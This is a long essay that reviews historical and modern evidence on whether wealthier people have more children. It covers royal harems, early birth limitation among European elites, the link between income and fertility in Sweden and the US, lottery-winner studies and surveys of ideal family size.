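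Roman men could have only one wife at a time, but they could also have sex with their slaves. In two 1992 articles, *Roman Polygyny* and *Roman Monogamy*, Betzig argued that rich Romans married one woman and had children with many. A slave's child was legally a slave and had no legal father, so an emperor who looks childless in the records may have had children. Monogamous marriage is therefore poor evidence that a ruler had few children, though unrecorded children can't be counted as evidence that he had many.

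Powerful men have also accepted laws against polygyny. Japan banned it in 1880, China in 1953, India in 1955 and Nepal in 1963, and most highly developed countries now enforce monogamous marriage even though their gaps in wealth are the largest in history (Henrich, 2012). Henrich argues that monogamy spread because it leaves fewer men without wives, which reduces crime and conflict and so helps the societies that adopt it. If so, the restraint came more from competition between societies than from rich men losing interest in polygyny. Still, men who wanted as many descendants as possible would have fought such laws hard.

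Famous cases can't show how common it was for powerful rulers to have many children or few. Moulay Ismail is in the textbooks because he had an extreme number of children, and a list of childless emperors is just as selective. A proper test would list rulers with similar power before looking at their families, then count the children of everyone on the list.

### Sex, status or offspring?

Without reliable contraception, a man who wants sex with many women and a man who wants many children will behave in much the same way, so we can't tell which a man wanted from the number of children he had. The useful evidence comes from situations in which the two desires lead to different choices.

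Moulay Ismail reportedly kept about 500 women in his harem. In Oberzaucher and Grammer's simulation, women beyond the first 65 to 110 added no children, because the limit was his own time and energy. They suggest that he may have wanted to keep the rest away from other men, but in a country of millions, doing so would barely have changed his share of the next generation. A desire for rank and possession explains the extra 400 women better than a wish for children does.

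Some rulers, with no law or neighbours to limit them, went on collecting women far past any practical use, and the women suffered terribly. This bears on the argument that human desires are satiable, because the moderation of modern billionaires may be partly due to such limits.

If Busnot was right about the smothered daughters, they are the clearest evidence that Moulay Ismail was not a fitness maximizer. A daughter carries as many of her father's genes as a son does, and an emperor could easily have fed several hundred girls and found them husbands. A mother who loses her baby can conceive again sooner, but he gained nothing from that because he had far more women than he needed.

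Rulers' guarding of their harems is harder to interpret. Fath-Ali Shah let no men into his harem except his sons and eunuchs, so he could be confident that the children were his. A man who cared only about his genes would do the same, but so would a jealous man who never thought about genes, since selection favoured jealousy partly because it secured paternity. The two motives should lead to different behaviour once a woman can no longer have the ruler's children. Moulay Ismail's concubines had to leave the harem at 30, yet by Busnot's account he had even former concubines strangled or mutilated if he suspected them of adultery. Since they were no longer bearing his children, this points to jealousy or pride.

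A ruler's choice of young women as partners is weak evidence that he was trying to have children, because sexual attraction evolved to favour signs of fertility. Relationships with partners who couldn't conceive are more informative. Hadrian's great attachment was to a young man, Antinous, and Nero went through a wedding with a castrated youth named Sporus. Affection for one woman can also reduce the number of children a ruler has. When Oberzaucher and Grammer let their simulated emperor fall in love, he had about a third fewer children on the Wilcox–Weinberg estimates.

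Rulers varied widely in how they treated children born outside marriage. Charles II of England had no surviving children with his wife but acknowledged at least a dozen by other women. He gave many of them titles and incomes, which looks like real care for children who could never inherit the throne. A Roman slave owner could leave his own children in slavery, which suggests that he had wanted only sex. Few records show which was more common, since fathers who ignored their children seldom left evidence of them.

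Many rulers also wanted an heir, which is a narrower goal than sex or a large family. Napoleon divorced Joséphine because she had not given him one. Having more than a few sons could be dangerous, because they fought over the throne. The Ottoman sultan Murad III reportedly had more than a hundred children. When he died in 1595, his son and successor, Mehmed III, had nineteen brothers strangled.

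## Why did European elites limit births before everyone else?

Rich families in western Europe had a milder version of the Ottoman sultans' trouble with too many sons, since every extra child needed land, a dowry or a respectable career. For a long time they still had more children than their poorer neighbours. Between about 1650 and 1800, though, many of them began to have far fewer, a century or more before most Europeans did.

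### When richer men left more children

English wills are a good source for the earlier pattern because a man usually mentioned his surviving children along with his land and money. Clark and Hamilton (2006), in *Survival of the Richest*, studied wills from 1585 to 1638 and found that the richest men left twice as many children as the poorest. Clark and Cummins, in *Malthus to Modernity*, extended the comparison to 14,865 men who died between 1500 and 1914. Among those who married before 1780, the richest tenth left 4.2 surviving children on average and the poorest tenth 2.4.

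Part of this pattern may arise because older men have had more time both to save money and to have children, but allowing for age at death only cut the richest tenth's advantage from 75% to 60%. Few very poor men left wills, so the figures for the poorest are less certain.

Children of the rich survived slightly more often, but most of the gap in surviving children came from births. The richest third of men had 5.8 births per marriage and the poorest third had 4.2. Wives in both groups married at about the same age, but the rich men's wives had babies closer together and kept having them until later in life. Wet nurses may be part of the reason, because breastfeeding delays the next conception and richer mothers could pay someone else to do it.

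In pre-industrial Germany, high-status men had more children mainly because their wives married younger. Ohler (2026), in *Selection and evolutionary growth in pre-industrial Germany*, used family registers from Wittgenstein, a poor, hilly area in the west, and ranked couples by the husband's occupation. The top group had about 0.8 more surviving children than the bottom one. Occupation is an imprecise measure of status, which tends to make the gap look smaller, and Ohler's corrected estimate is one to two children. Women who married high-status men did so about three years younger, which accounts for about five-sixths of the difference in births. Child deaths, childlessness and lifelong celibacy hardly varied with status.

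The pattern was common but not universal. *Socio-economic status and fertility decline* compares five local populations in Europe and North America and finds that the upper classes did not always have high fertility before the general decline. English ducal families were another exception. Clark and Cummins cite T. H. Hollingsworth's finding that these families generally left fewer surviving children than the English average between 1350 and 1729.

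### The groups that stopped early

In 1986 the Italian demographer Massimo Livi-Bacci reviewed studies of groups that had limited births well before the fertility decline of the late nineteenth century. They were mainly aristocracies, prosperous townspeople and Jewish communities, including those of Florence and Livorno. Many Italian Jews were far from rich, so wealth can't be the whole explanation. Living in towns probably mattered too, and many aristocrats spent much of the year in town.

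Births fell fastest among France's dukes and peers, the highest rank of its nobility. Wives who married young averaged about six births per marriage in the second half of the seventeenth century, under three in the first half of the eighteenth, and about two in the second half. The British peerage changed much more slowly. Its marriages still produced four or five births on average through most of the eighteenth century, with a dip for people born around 1700, and the lasting decline came only in the nineteenth.

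The most detailed evidence comes from Geneva. In 1956 the French demographer Louis Henry published a study of nineteen families from the city's ruling class, using genealogies that included children who died young. He grouped the marriages by the husband's year of birth. The last two columns of the table cover only women who married at 20 to 24 and whose marriage lasted until they were at least 45, so the early death of a spouse doesn't distort the figures.

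| Husband born | Births per marriage, all couples | Births, wife married at 20–24 | Mother's age at last birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1600 | 4.5 | 6.9 | about 38.5 |
| 1600–1649 | 5.4 | 7.9 | about 38.5 |
| 1650–1699 | 3.6 | 5.4 | about 34 |
| 1700–1899 | 2.9, falling to 2.0 | 3.2 | about 32 |

The samples are small, and some groups include fewer than twenty such marriages, but the fall is too large to be chance.

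Rich English families began limiting births about a century after the Genevans. In the richest third, births per marriage fell from 5.8 for couples who married before 1780 to 4.2 for those who married in the following hundred years. Poorer men had slightly more children than before, and the number of surviving children converged at about 3.2 in every wealth group. By contrast, in four French villages that Cummins studied separately, the rich of the early nineteenth century had much smaller families than the poor.

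### How to detect birth limitation in old records

Parish registers don't record whether couples tried to prevent births, and a small family may only mean that the couple married late or that one of them died early. Demographers therefore look at the mother's age at her last birth. Couples who do nothing to prevent pregnancy go on having children until the woman can no longer conceive, so her last birth usually comes in her late thirties or early forties. A couple who want four children and have them by the time she is 30 will try to stop there. When the average age at last birth drops by six years, as it did in Geneva, couples are almost certainly stopping on purpose, since better nutrition doesn't make women infertile at 32.

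Desjardins, Bideau and Brunet compared 2,226 married women in Quebec, where couples did little to limit births, with 994 in four villages of the French Jura. The age at last birth stayed high in Quebec but fell steadily in the French villages into the late nineteenth century, by which time couples there were limiting their families.

Another test uses women's age at marriage. Henry calculated the yearly chance of a birth at each age for Genevan wives whose husbands were born before 1650. It was 0.344 at ages 15–19, then 0.461, 0.426, 0.380, 0.281, 0.132 and 0.017 in the five-year groups that followed. A woman who married halfway through the first group spent 2.5 years in it and five in each of the others, so she could expect 0.344 × 2.5 + (0.461 + 0.426 + 0.380 + 0.281 + 0.132 + 0.017) × 5, or about 9.3 births. By the same calculation, a woman who married at about 22 could expect 7.3 births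 and one who married at about 27 could expect 5.1, so each five-year delay meant at least two fewer births.

After 1700 the corresponding averages were 3.9, 3.2 and 3.2. Marrying at 22 or at 27 no longer made a difference, because most couples had time to have as many children as they wanted either way.

Elite couples limited births by slowing down after their second child. Half of first babies conceived within marriage still arrived within a year of the wedding, and the second usually came soon after. In families that ended with four children, the average gap between the third and fourth was more than five years.

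Some of those late babies must have been accidents, but Henry showed that not all of them were. If they had been, the most common length of the long gaps would have been under about 40 months, but it was probably over 50. He thought many couples had changed their minds. A woman might want no more children after a difficult birth, or while she had two small ones, and then want another once they were older. Other couples had a late baby after losing a child. These couples had less a fixed target than a wish for children that weakened after the second and sometimes came back.

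### How they did it without modern contraceptives

Elites had long limited their number of descendants by restricting who married. Younger sons went into the Church or the army, and Catholic families sent daughters to convents. Around 1600, roughly half of Venice's patrician women were nuns. Calvinist Geneva had no convents, but many of its young men emigrated, and the rest married later. Men born in 1550–99 first married at 27 on average, and those born in 1650–99 at nearly 33. Women's average age at marriage rose from 21 to 26 by the early eighteenth century.

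Late marriage can't explain why married women stopped having children at 32. To stop, couples relied mostly on withdrawal, along with abstinence and probably some abortion. Condoms made of animal gut existed, but men used them mainly to avoid venereal disease. In letters from the 1670s, the French noblewoman Madame de Sévigné urged her daughter to sleep apart from her husband to avoid another pregnancy. A century later, the French writer Moheau complained that "fatal secrets" for cheating nature had reached even the villages. Neither measured how common these practices were, but their remarks show that people knew how to avoid a pregnancy and sometimes wanted to.

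### Four explanations

**Better child survival explains at most part of the decline.** Parents who want two sons to reach adulthood need fewer births if more babies survive, but they should still end up with about the same number of surviving children. In the richest third of English families, that number fell from 3.9 to 3.1, although survival had improved only slightly. The share of the richest tenth of married men who died without a living child also rose, from 12% to 20%, which is hard to reconcile with careful planning for an heir. In Geneva, life expectancy at birth rose from about 35 years for people born in the late seventeenth century to about 43 for the next two generations, so better survival may have encouraged small families there. But births per marriage nearly halved, and survival improved far too little to make up for that.

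Elite families may have limited births to keep their estates whole, but the evidence from inheritance customs is mixed. English landowners could leave nearly everything to the eldest son, so younger children threatened the estate less, and British peers kept having large families for longer. French dukes could also favour the eldest, yet they began limiting births early. In Wittgenstein, where families divided land among the heirs, the better-off still had more children. The French Revolution's laws requiring more equal inheritance may have affected family size among ordinary landowners, but they came about a century too late to explain the dukes' smaller families.

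**Maintaining a family's rank became more expensive.** Even younger children who didn't inherit the estate needed dowries, schooling or army commissions to live as their parents did. This is one form of the quantity-quality trade-off, in which having more children leaves parents less to invest in each one. Geneva fits this well. Twice as many members of its ruling families reached adulthood in the generations born in 1650–99 as in those born a century earlier, and the small republic didn't have enough suitable positions for them. Henry blamed this crowding for much of the emigration and late marriage. It would also have given couples a good reason to have fewer sons.

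In England the evidence is weaker. The gap between skilled and unskilled wages didn't widen, as it should have if education had begun to pay better. Clark and Cummins have also found no sign so far that growing up in a large family harmed a child's prospects more after 1780 than before.

Cummins, in *Why did fertility decline*, puts more emphasis on the chance of moving up socially than on the cost of children. He argues that parents care about their standing relative to others, so they have fewer children when a small family can help them rise. In his English and French data, births fell where inequality was lower and more people changed their social position. Small families could have caused some of that movement, so the link doesn't prove his explanation.

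European elites may have limited births first because their beliefs changed. Clark and Cummins take this possibility seriously because rich English families changed their behaviour within about forty years, whereas literacy, town life and occupations had been changing slowly for centuries. France also began limiting births long before England, although England industrialised first. The obvious English source of a new belief is Thomas Malthus's *Essay on the Principle of Population*, which warned of overpopulation, but it came out in 1798, after the fertility gap between rich and poor had narrowed among couples who married in the 1760s and 1770s. Fertility also fell among wealthy men in every occupation, whereas a new idea ought to have spread first among educated professionals.

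Religious teaching may have mattered in France. A catechism printed for the diocese of Nantes in 1689 taught married people that the blessing of marriage was to have children who served and feared God, not just to have children. Parents who took this seriously had a reason to want fewer children and to raise them better. But Catholic dukes, Calvinist patricians and Italian Jews all limited births early, so no single doctrine can have been necessary.

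Concern for rank fits the most cases, since it explains why people with a position to lose were the first to limit births. It doesn't explain the timing, because rich families had already worried about rank for centuries. Nobody has a convincing account of why that worry began to reduce births around 1700 in Paris and around 1780 in Surrey.

### What the early decline rules out

Rich couples were having small families long before the pill, so modern contraception can't have been necessary. The usual example of misgeneralization, sexual desire in a world with contraception, doesn't fit these couples. To limit births, an eighteenth-century duke and his wife had to interrupt sex or give it up. Sexual desire was pulling them towards more children, and they resisted it because something else mattered more to them.

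Poverty can't explain why European elites limited births first. A Genevan patrician in 1750 could have fed eight children at least as easily as his great-grandfather had. But he might not have been able to keep all eight in the style of his class, and he apparently cared more about that than about having the extra children.

Status-seeking is the learned drive that best fits this behaviour. In Tudor and Stuart England, a man who got richer could expect more surviving children, so seeking status and wanting a large family led to much the same result. By the eighteenth century, keeping a high position could mean having three children where earlier generations had seven. Selection could not have changed people's desires much in two or three generations, so the difference must come from their circumstances. This looks like misgeneralization, unless the smaller families eventually left more great-grandchildren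 than the large ones.

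## Do richer people have fewer children today?

For most of the twentieth century, richer and better-educated people in industrial countries had smaller families than their poorer neighbours. In *Social versus reproductive success* (1986), the demographer Daniel Vining argued that this pattern contradicts the basic claim of sociobiology, the evolutionary study of social behaviour. According to that claim, individuals use favourable conditions to increase their genes' share of the next generation. People with money, talent and social success should therefore have more children than others, but in modern cities they had fewer. Vining called this the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology.

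He found one exception. Among people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when birth rates were rising, the more successful had larger families. Sociobiologists often cited these generations in support of their theory, but in the generations before and after them, the more successful had smaller families.

Evolutionary psychologists such as Donald Symons, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides weren't surprised that richer people have fewer children. In their view, people act on evolved drives rather than maximizing fitness, and in modern life those drives respond to cues that hunter-gatherers never met. They concluded that researchers can learn little about how the mind evolved by "counting babies" in a modern city.

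Human behavioural ecologists, who study how people adjust their behaviour to local conditions, disagreed. Paul Turke argued that researchers can discover which cues matter by recording where people's behaviour still raises their fitness and where it doesn't. Stulp, Sear and Barrett (2016), in *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, side with Turke, though they agree that nobody has a general fitness-maximizing mechanism. They say that without figures on births, the idea that modern behaviour is mismatched to its surroundings is only an assumption.

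Much of this debate was about how to interpret Vining's facts, but later data have complicated the facts themselves. Whether richer people have fewer children depends on which people and what kind of wealth researchers compare.

### Countries, neighbours and windfalls

The claim that richer people have fewer children can mean that rich countries have lower fertility than poor ones, that rich people have fewer children than poor people in the same country, or that people have fewer children with extra money than they would without it.

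Fertility differs most between countries. Women aged 40 to 50 had an average of 7.6 children in Niger in 2012 and 1.8 in Ukraine in 2007. But countries also differ in child deaths, schooling, contraception and the jobs open to women, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of wealth. Ukraine was also not a rich country in 2007. Some demographers have found that, among the most developed countries, those that are better off have slightly higher fertility.

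A pattern between groups can also be the reverse of the pattern within each group. Suppose poor farmers in a village have five children and rich farmers have six, while in a nearby town, where every clerk is richer than every farmer, poor clerks have two and rich clerks have three. Richer families are larger in both places, but the clerks average three fewer children than the farmers. Researchers found something like this in Mongolia, where people with more resources had fewer children overall but more within the urban and rural groups.

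In *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries*, the anthropologists Hackman and Hruschka (2020) tried to separate these effects using surveys of 562,324 women aged 40 to 50. A family that owns a television and a car has money, but it probably also has access to paid work that rewards schooling, which sharpens the trade-off between having more children and investing more in each one. Land and livestock are signs of wealth without the same access to jobs.

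Hackman and Hruschka therefore used market goods, farm wealth and years of education to estimate "economic capacity" (what a household can afford) and "market opportunities" (its chances of turning schooling into a good job), neither of which they could observe directly. They compared each woman with her neighbours, usually in a cluster of 20 to 50 households, so differences between villages could not produce the result.

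Women with greater economic capacity had slightly more children. A gap of four standard deviations, roughly the distance from the bottom 2% to the top 2%, was associated with 0.5 to 0.85 more children. The same gap in market opportunities was associated with about two fewer. Across the 151 surveys, the effect of economic capacity was positive in 87% and the effect of market opportunities was negative in 99%.

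These estimates depend on the choice of measures. Hackman and Hruschka decided in advance that land and livestock reflect economic capacity and education reflects opportunity. But farmers may have more children partly because children can work on the farm, and education may lower births by teaching women about contraception or introducing them to people with small families. Still, the results suggest that richer people in poorer countries have smaller families mostly because of the jobs and schools that come with wealth.

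### Lifetime income in Sweden

Income at any one age is a poor guide to whether someone is rich. A future surgeon may earn little at 28, and a mother on leave may earn little at 32. In *The relationship between life-course accumulated income and childbearing* (2022), the demographer Martin Kolk instead used tax registers to add up the yearly incomes of Swedes born between 1940 and 1970. He counted income from age 20 to 60, or up to 2012 for people who were younger than 60 then. The registers identify the father of more than 99% of children, so he could count men's children about as well as women's.

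Men with higher lifetime incomes had more children in every generation. Those with the lowest incomes averaged fewer than 1.5 children by age 50, and men with higher incomes averaged well over two. The richest men born in 1940 averaged nearly 3.5 children, and the richest born later averaged about 2.5. These groups are small, so their averages are less certain.

Men born in 1940 turned 20 in 1960, when Vining's exceptional period was ending, so their positive pattern can't be part of that exception. But Sweden may always have been unusual, since earlier researchers found a less clear pattern there than in most other rich countries.

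The link between Swedish women's own incomes and how many children they had changed direction. Among women born in 1940, those with very low incomes had the most children. Among those born in 1950, women with incomes somewhat below the middle of the range had the most. Among those born in 1960, women with incomes slightly above the middle had the most, and women with very low incomes had the fewest.

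The early figures don't mean that poor households had the most children, because many women with little income were housewives whose husbands earned good wages. More women then took paid jobs, and the state introduced parental leave and expanded subsidised day care. A woman's own income became a larger part of her family's budget, and she lost less of it when she had children.

The size of this change depends on what counts as income. Kolk's main measure, disposable income, includes parental leave payments and child allowances, which Sweden normally pays to the mother. Each child therefore slightly raises a woman's recorded income, which strengthens the positive link. Kolk reports in *Income and fertility* that when he counted only earnings from work, the pattern for women didn't turn positive until the generation born in 1970. Women in that generation who had two children by 42 had earned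 more than childless women, even though they had spent an average of over two years out of work.

None of this proves that a higher income makes people have more children. Fathers may earn more because they work longer hours or because employers promote them more readily, and people who want families may choose steadier careers. Kolk designed the study to show whether richer people have more children, and he says it can't show why.

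### Poor men without children

Much of the Swedish gap comes from men who have no children. In Stockholm University's *Swedes with high incomes have more children*, Kolk says that rich people are more likely to have two, three or four children, while many people with low incomes have none. He says rich people don't have very large families. Under 1.5% of the population has five or more children.

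Suppose 35% of poor men are childless and the rest average 2.2 children, while 10% of rich men are childless and the rest average 2.4. Poor men then average 1.43 children overall and rich men 2.16, a gap of 0.73. If only 10% of poor men were childless, their average would rise to 1.98 and the gap would shrink to 0.18. In this example, childlessness accounts for three-quarters of the gap, and fathers in the two groups have nearly the same number of children.

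Kolk suspects that a growing number of people with low incomes cannot find a partner and so do not have children. This seems plausible for men, whose marriage prospects depend more on their income than women's do. But illness, disability or addiction could also leave a man both poor and single, in which case money alone might not help him find a partner.

If Kolk is right, the positive link in men reflects the obstacles poor men face more than how rich men use their money. A man who goes from poor to comfortable becomes much more likely to have a first child, while one who goes from comfortable to rich becomes a little more likely to have a third or fourth.

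### Income and education in other countries

American men and women also show different patterns. The sociologist Rosemary Hopcroft has found in several studies that men with higher personal incomes have more children and women with higher personal incomes have fewer. In one of them, on how many partners people had had children with, she analysed men and women separately and treated income, net worth and education as separate measures, as the corrected tables in Hopcroft (2021), *Corrigendum*, show. Many studies that report a negative link between income and number of children use household income or combine the sexes, and either choice can hide a positive link among men.

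*Marriage in the Melting Pot*, a study of family size and ancestry in the United States, found that women with higher incomes of their own were less likely to have had a child, while women whose husbands had higher incomes were more likely to. The two incomes should be analyzed separately, because combining them would partly cancel out their opposite effects.

More education can also go with fewer children even when higher income goes with more. *Measuring Childlessness Among Middle-Aged and Older Americans* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2020) used a 2016 survey of 19,929 people aged 50 and over. Among those who had not finished high school, 9.6% had no biological children, compared with 12.3% of those who had stopped at high school and 17.4% of those with more education. Years of study delay marriage, and well-educated women often give up more pay when they stop work, so a degree can reduce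 births even if the higher income that comes with it doesn't.

In Japan, the link between having a university degree and having children differs for men and women. *Salaries, degrees, and babies*, which uses national surveys of people born between 1943 and 1975, shows that men with degrees were more likely to have children than other men in every generation but the oldest. Women born between 1956 and 1970 were less likely to have children if they had a degree. For women born between 1971 and 1975, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

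These studies suggest that Vining's inverse relationship held best for education and women's own earnings, at a time when few women could combine a career with a family. It held much less well for men's incomes. Kolk predicts that a positive link between income and births will appear in more countries this century. The recent steep fall in births among poorer and less educated women fits his prediction, though it is too early to know how many children these women will eventually have.

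### What lottery winners do

Becker, the economist who began much of this research in 1960, thought people want children and would have more if they were richer. He argued that high earners have small families because their time is worth more. A lawyer who takes a year off to look after a baby gives up more money than a shop assistant does, so a high wage makes a child both easier to afford and more expensive. A lottery prize makes children easier to afford without raising the pay a parent gives up. Luck also decides who wins, so winners don't differ from other players in ambition or health.

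Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Fortunate Families?*, studied about 77,000 Swedes who were between 18 and 44 when they played one of three lotteries. In the first, scratch card winners drew a prize of 50,000 to 5 million kronor on a daily television show, and winnings differed only by chance among people who drew under the same rules in the same year. The second was a subscription lottery, in which the economists matched each big winner with up to 100 people who held the same number of tickets and won nothing. The third gave savers a monthly chance of a prize in place of some of their interest, and the economists compared people who won large and small prizes in the same draw.

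Men had 0.056 more children in the next ten years for each million kronor they won, an increase of about 14%. A million kronor was then about $140,000, or between five and six years of income for the typical Swede. Women also seemed to have slightly more children, but the estimates were too uncertain to rule out that the money had no effect on them, or to show that it affected men and women differently. The difference between men and women was clearest among winners over 35, probably because many women of that age could no longer easily conceive.

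Winning a million kronor raised an unmarried man's chance of marrying within five years by 4.7 percentage points, and the effect seemed to be concentrated among men with below-average incomes. Cesarini and colleagues estimate that extra time spent married accounts for 20% to 40% of the rise in men's births. The effect on births looked largest among winners who were single and childless. These results support the idea that lack of money keeps some poor men from becoming fathers, although the estimates for these subgroups are rough.

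Bulman, Goodman and Isen (2025), in *The Effect of Financial Resources on Marriage and Fertility*, did a similar study in the United States with more than 888,000 people aged 25 to 44 who won at least $1,000 in state lotteries between 2000 and 2019. They traced the winners' children through applications for Social Security cards, which parents usually fill in at the hospital.

US tax records don't show which lottery game a person played, so Bulman and colleagues couldn't assume that winners of large and small prizes were alike. They measured how each winner's family changed after the win, then compared those changes between winners of large and small prizes. They repeated the calculation for people who would win six years later, as if those people had already won. For example, they compared a 25-year-old winner with someone who won at 31, using that person's records from age 25. If the later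 winners of large prizes were already forming families faster than the later winners of small ones, the economists could subtract that difference.

The correction mattered because marriages and births rose slightly soon after even tiny prizes, and a few thousand dollars could hardly have caused those rises. A study that compared only current and future winners would have attributed them to the money.

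American lottery winners had children sooner but not more of them. In the year after the win, each $100,000 added 0.4 births per 100 winners, or 0.9 per 100 among those who were previously childless. The effect vanished in later years, and after five years Bulman and colleagues could rule out an increase of more than 0.01 children per $100,000. Only prizes above $1 million seemed to produce slightly larger families, and that result was barely statistically significant.

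Over half of the early births came with a new marriage. Parents who had a child sooner because of the money were also unusually likely to be neither working nor studying afterwards, so the prize may have let them stay at home with the baby.

The Swedish and American results may not conflict. Swedish winners of both sexes had 0.029 more children after five years per million kronor, or about 0.02 per $100,000. The margin of error, about 0.004 to 0.04, includes the American limit of 0.01. Bulman and colleagues think differences in law and social conditions are a more likely explanation for any gap than the methods used. Some of the extra Swedish births may also just have come earlier, since a man who won at 25 could still have many children after the ten years ended.

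Winners in Taiwan behaved more like those in Sweden. Tsai, Han and colleagues (2025) found that a prize of NT$5 million, roughly $160,000, raised the number of children by 0.06 on average. Most of the effect came from childless people having a first child, and about 29% of it came through marriage.

Lottery prizes don't seem to reduce births in any of these studies, so money in itself is unlikely to be why people in rich countries have small families. The cause is probably something else that comes with a country's growing wealth, such as longer schooling, better-paid work for women, cheaper contraception or new ideas about how parents should live. Lottery studies can't identify which, because a prize makes one household richer without changing the society around it.

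### One more child or ten?

The positive effects are very small compared with what the money could buy. The table converts each lottery result into prize money per extra birth.

| Winners | Extra children per $100,000 won | Prize money per extra child |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish men, after ten years | 0.04 | about $2.5 million |
| All Swedish winners, after five years | 0.02 | about $4.8 million |
| Taiwanese winners | about 0.04 | about $2.7 million |
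| American winners, after five years | under 0.01 | over $10 million |

If a child costs about $234,000, as the US government estimates, Swedish men spent about 9% of their prizes on children they would not otherwise have had. If they had spent all of the money that way, the average winner of a million kronor would have had 0.6 more children, about ten times the actual increase. The true share is probably below 9%, because the Swedish state pays for much of a child's care and education.

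Differences in lifetime income are much larger than most lottery prizes, but they are associated with only modest differences in births. In Kolk's Swedish register data, the richest men born in 1950 or 1960 had about one more child than the poorest. In England before 1780, the gap was nearly two surviving children. Even the richest of these Swedish men had fewer children than many poor farming families have in Niger.

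Sweden has too few billionaires for its registers to give a reliable average for that group. The registers do cover many people who could easily have paid for five or six children, and very few of them had that many.

Vining's puzzle remains in a weaker form. He expected evolutionary theorists to explain why successful people have fewer children, but successful men in Sweden and the United States no longer do, if they ever did. Theorists still have to explain why successful people have so few more children than others. The Taiwanese winners who already had children offer a clue. Their prizes led to few extra births, but they spent more on the children they had, by buying homes near better schools or paying for study abroad.

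## Does the desire for children stop at two?

The Taiwanese lottery winners who were already parents may have spent their prizes on homes and schools because they had as many children as they wanted. Or they may have wanted more children but lacked something the money couldn't buy, such as time or a willing partner. Either would explain why rich people have small families, but only the first supports the reassuring view that desires weaken once people have a moderate amount of what they want.

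### Satiable desires and expensive ones

Suppose a parent's desire for children is satiable, so that each child is worth less to the parent than the last. The parent values a first child at 100, a second at 60, a third at 25, a fourth at 10 and a fifth at 2, and values the money and effort needed to raise each child at 30. The parent stops at two because a third child is worth less than the money and effort required. If the value of that money and effort falls to 15, a third child becomes worth having, and if it falls to 5, so does a fourth.

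Another parent values each additional child at 100, no matter how many they already have. Raising children takes a lot of resources, but this parent's desire for more never weakens, so they stop only when they run out of resources. The table compares the two parents when each has 300 to spend.

| Cost of each child | Children, if each is worth less than the last | Children, if each is worth 100 |
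|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 10 |
| 15 | 3 | 20 |
| 5 | 4 | 60 |

A parent who wants only two children and a parent who wants more would both have two if each had 70 to spend and a child cost 30. Their families would start to differ if the parents became richer or children became cheaper. But lottery wins lead to few extra births, and most billionaires don't have very large families.

Money is an imperfect test of whether the desire for children stops at two, because each child may be a greater burden than the last in ways that money doesn't fully relieve. A parent who values every child at 100 will also stop at two if exhaustion or age raises the burden from 30 for the first child to 60 for the second and 110 for the third. Surveys and records of who has a third child can help distinguish this rising burden from a desire that stops at two.

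### How many children people call ideal

*Two Is Best?* (Sobotka and Beaujouan, 2014) analysed 168 surveys from 37 European countries between 1979 and 2012 in which women of reproductive age said how many children a family should ideally have. Six in ten women chose two, and the share was similar in every part of Europe. The average ideal was about 2.2 children in most countries, and it had moved towards two in countries where it was once larger. An ideal of one child was becoming slightly more common, but only one survey, from eastern Germany, had an average well below replacement level.

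Americans prefer somewhat larger families. Gallup's *Americans' Ideal Family Size Remains Above Two Children* puts the average ideal at 2.7 children in July 2025. Two was the most popular answer, at 40%, followed by three at 27% and four at 11%. Only 4% wanted five or more, and 6% chose one or none. The average was 3.6 when Gallup first asked in 1936 and stayed above three until the late 1960s. It has been between 2.4 and 2.7 since the 1980s.

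In France, the average ideal number of children fell from 2.7 in 1998 to 2.3 in 2024, according to the national surveys compared in *People in France want fewer children* (Bouchet-Valat and Toulemon, 2025). The share choosing two rose from 47% to 65%, mostly because fewer people chose three or more.

Respondents to the French surveys also said how many children they intended to have themselves. The average fell from 2.5 in 2005 to 1.9 in 2024 among women under 30, and from 2.3 to 1.8 among men under 30. In 2024, more of these young adults planned to have no children or one than three or more, the reverse of 2005. Bouchet-Valat and Toulemon think young people used to see two children as a minimum and now tend to see two as a maximum.

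South Koreans' ideal family size is lower still, but two children is just as popular a choice. In Hankook Research's *2025 자녀‧육아인식조사* (2025), an online survey of 1,000 adults, 62% chose two, 17% one and 15% three. The average was 1.9 overall, 1.6 among people under 40 and 2.3 among those over 70. The average ideal among Japanese couples has also fallen. It was 2.48 children in 2005, according to a national survey summarised in *国民の結婚、出生に関する希望*, and a Nara Prefecture report gives a more recent figure of 2.25.

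### The gap between ideals and births

In nearly every rich country, people have fewer children than they call ideal. The European figures in the table come from the Institute for Family Studies' *The ideal and reality in European family size*, which draws on Sobotka and Beaujouan.

| Country | Average ideal | Births per woman |
|---|---|---|
| Poland, early 2010s | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Spain, early 2010s | 2.1 | 1.3 |
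| Germany, early 2010s | about 2 | 1.4 |
| France, early 2010s | 2.5 | about 2 |
| United States, 2025 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| South Korea, 2025 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

These gaps probably overstate how many wanted children are never born, because some women are only postponing births. Also, people who call three children ideal for a family may not want three themselves.

Following the same generation over time gives a better measure. When French women born in the 1970s were 25 to 34, a survey asked how many children they wanted, and they ended up having 0.5 fewer on average than they had wanted. Since they had about two children each, they must have wanted roughly two and a half.

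Married couples in Japan planned to have 2.01 children in recent national figures, 0.24 below their ideal, but the country's fertility rate is 1.14. Births outside marriage are rare in Japan, so most of the difference comes from people who don't marry or who marry late. In a 2026 survey of people aged 20 to 39, 42.4% of unmarried Japanese said they had no plans to marry, compared with 18.6% of unmarried Koreans (Seo, 2026, *42% of unmarried Japanese say they will never marry*).

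### What parents do after a second child

American mothers of two are much less likely to have another child than mothers of one are. According to the Pew Research Center, 22% of mothers aged 40 to 44 in 2014 had one child, 41% had two, 24% had three and 14% had four or more. So about 78% of mothers had a second child, but only 48% of those with two had a third, and 37% of those with three had a fourth.

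These figures understate how quickly the desire fades in a typical parent. The mothers who have a third child are mostly those who like large families, so they should be more willing than average to have a fourth. If each woman's desire stayed constant, the chance of another birth would rise with family size, as the less keen stopped having children. The chance falls instead, though age and tiredness may explain part of the fall.

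The drop after two is fairly recent. In 1976, 73% of American mothers aged 40 to 44 who had a second child had gone on to a third, and 62% of those who had a third had gone on to a fourth. In France, among adults who intended to have at least two children, the share who wanted three or more fell from 46% in 2005 to 33% in 2024.

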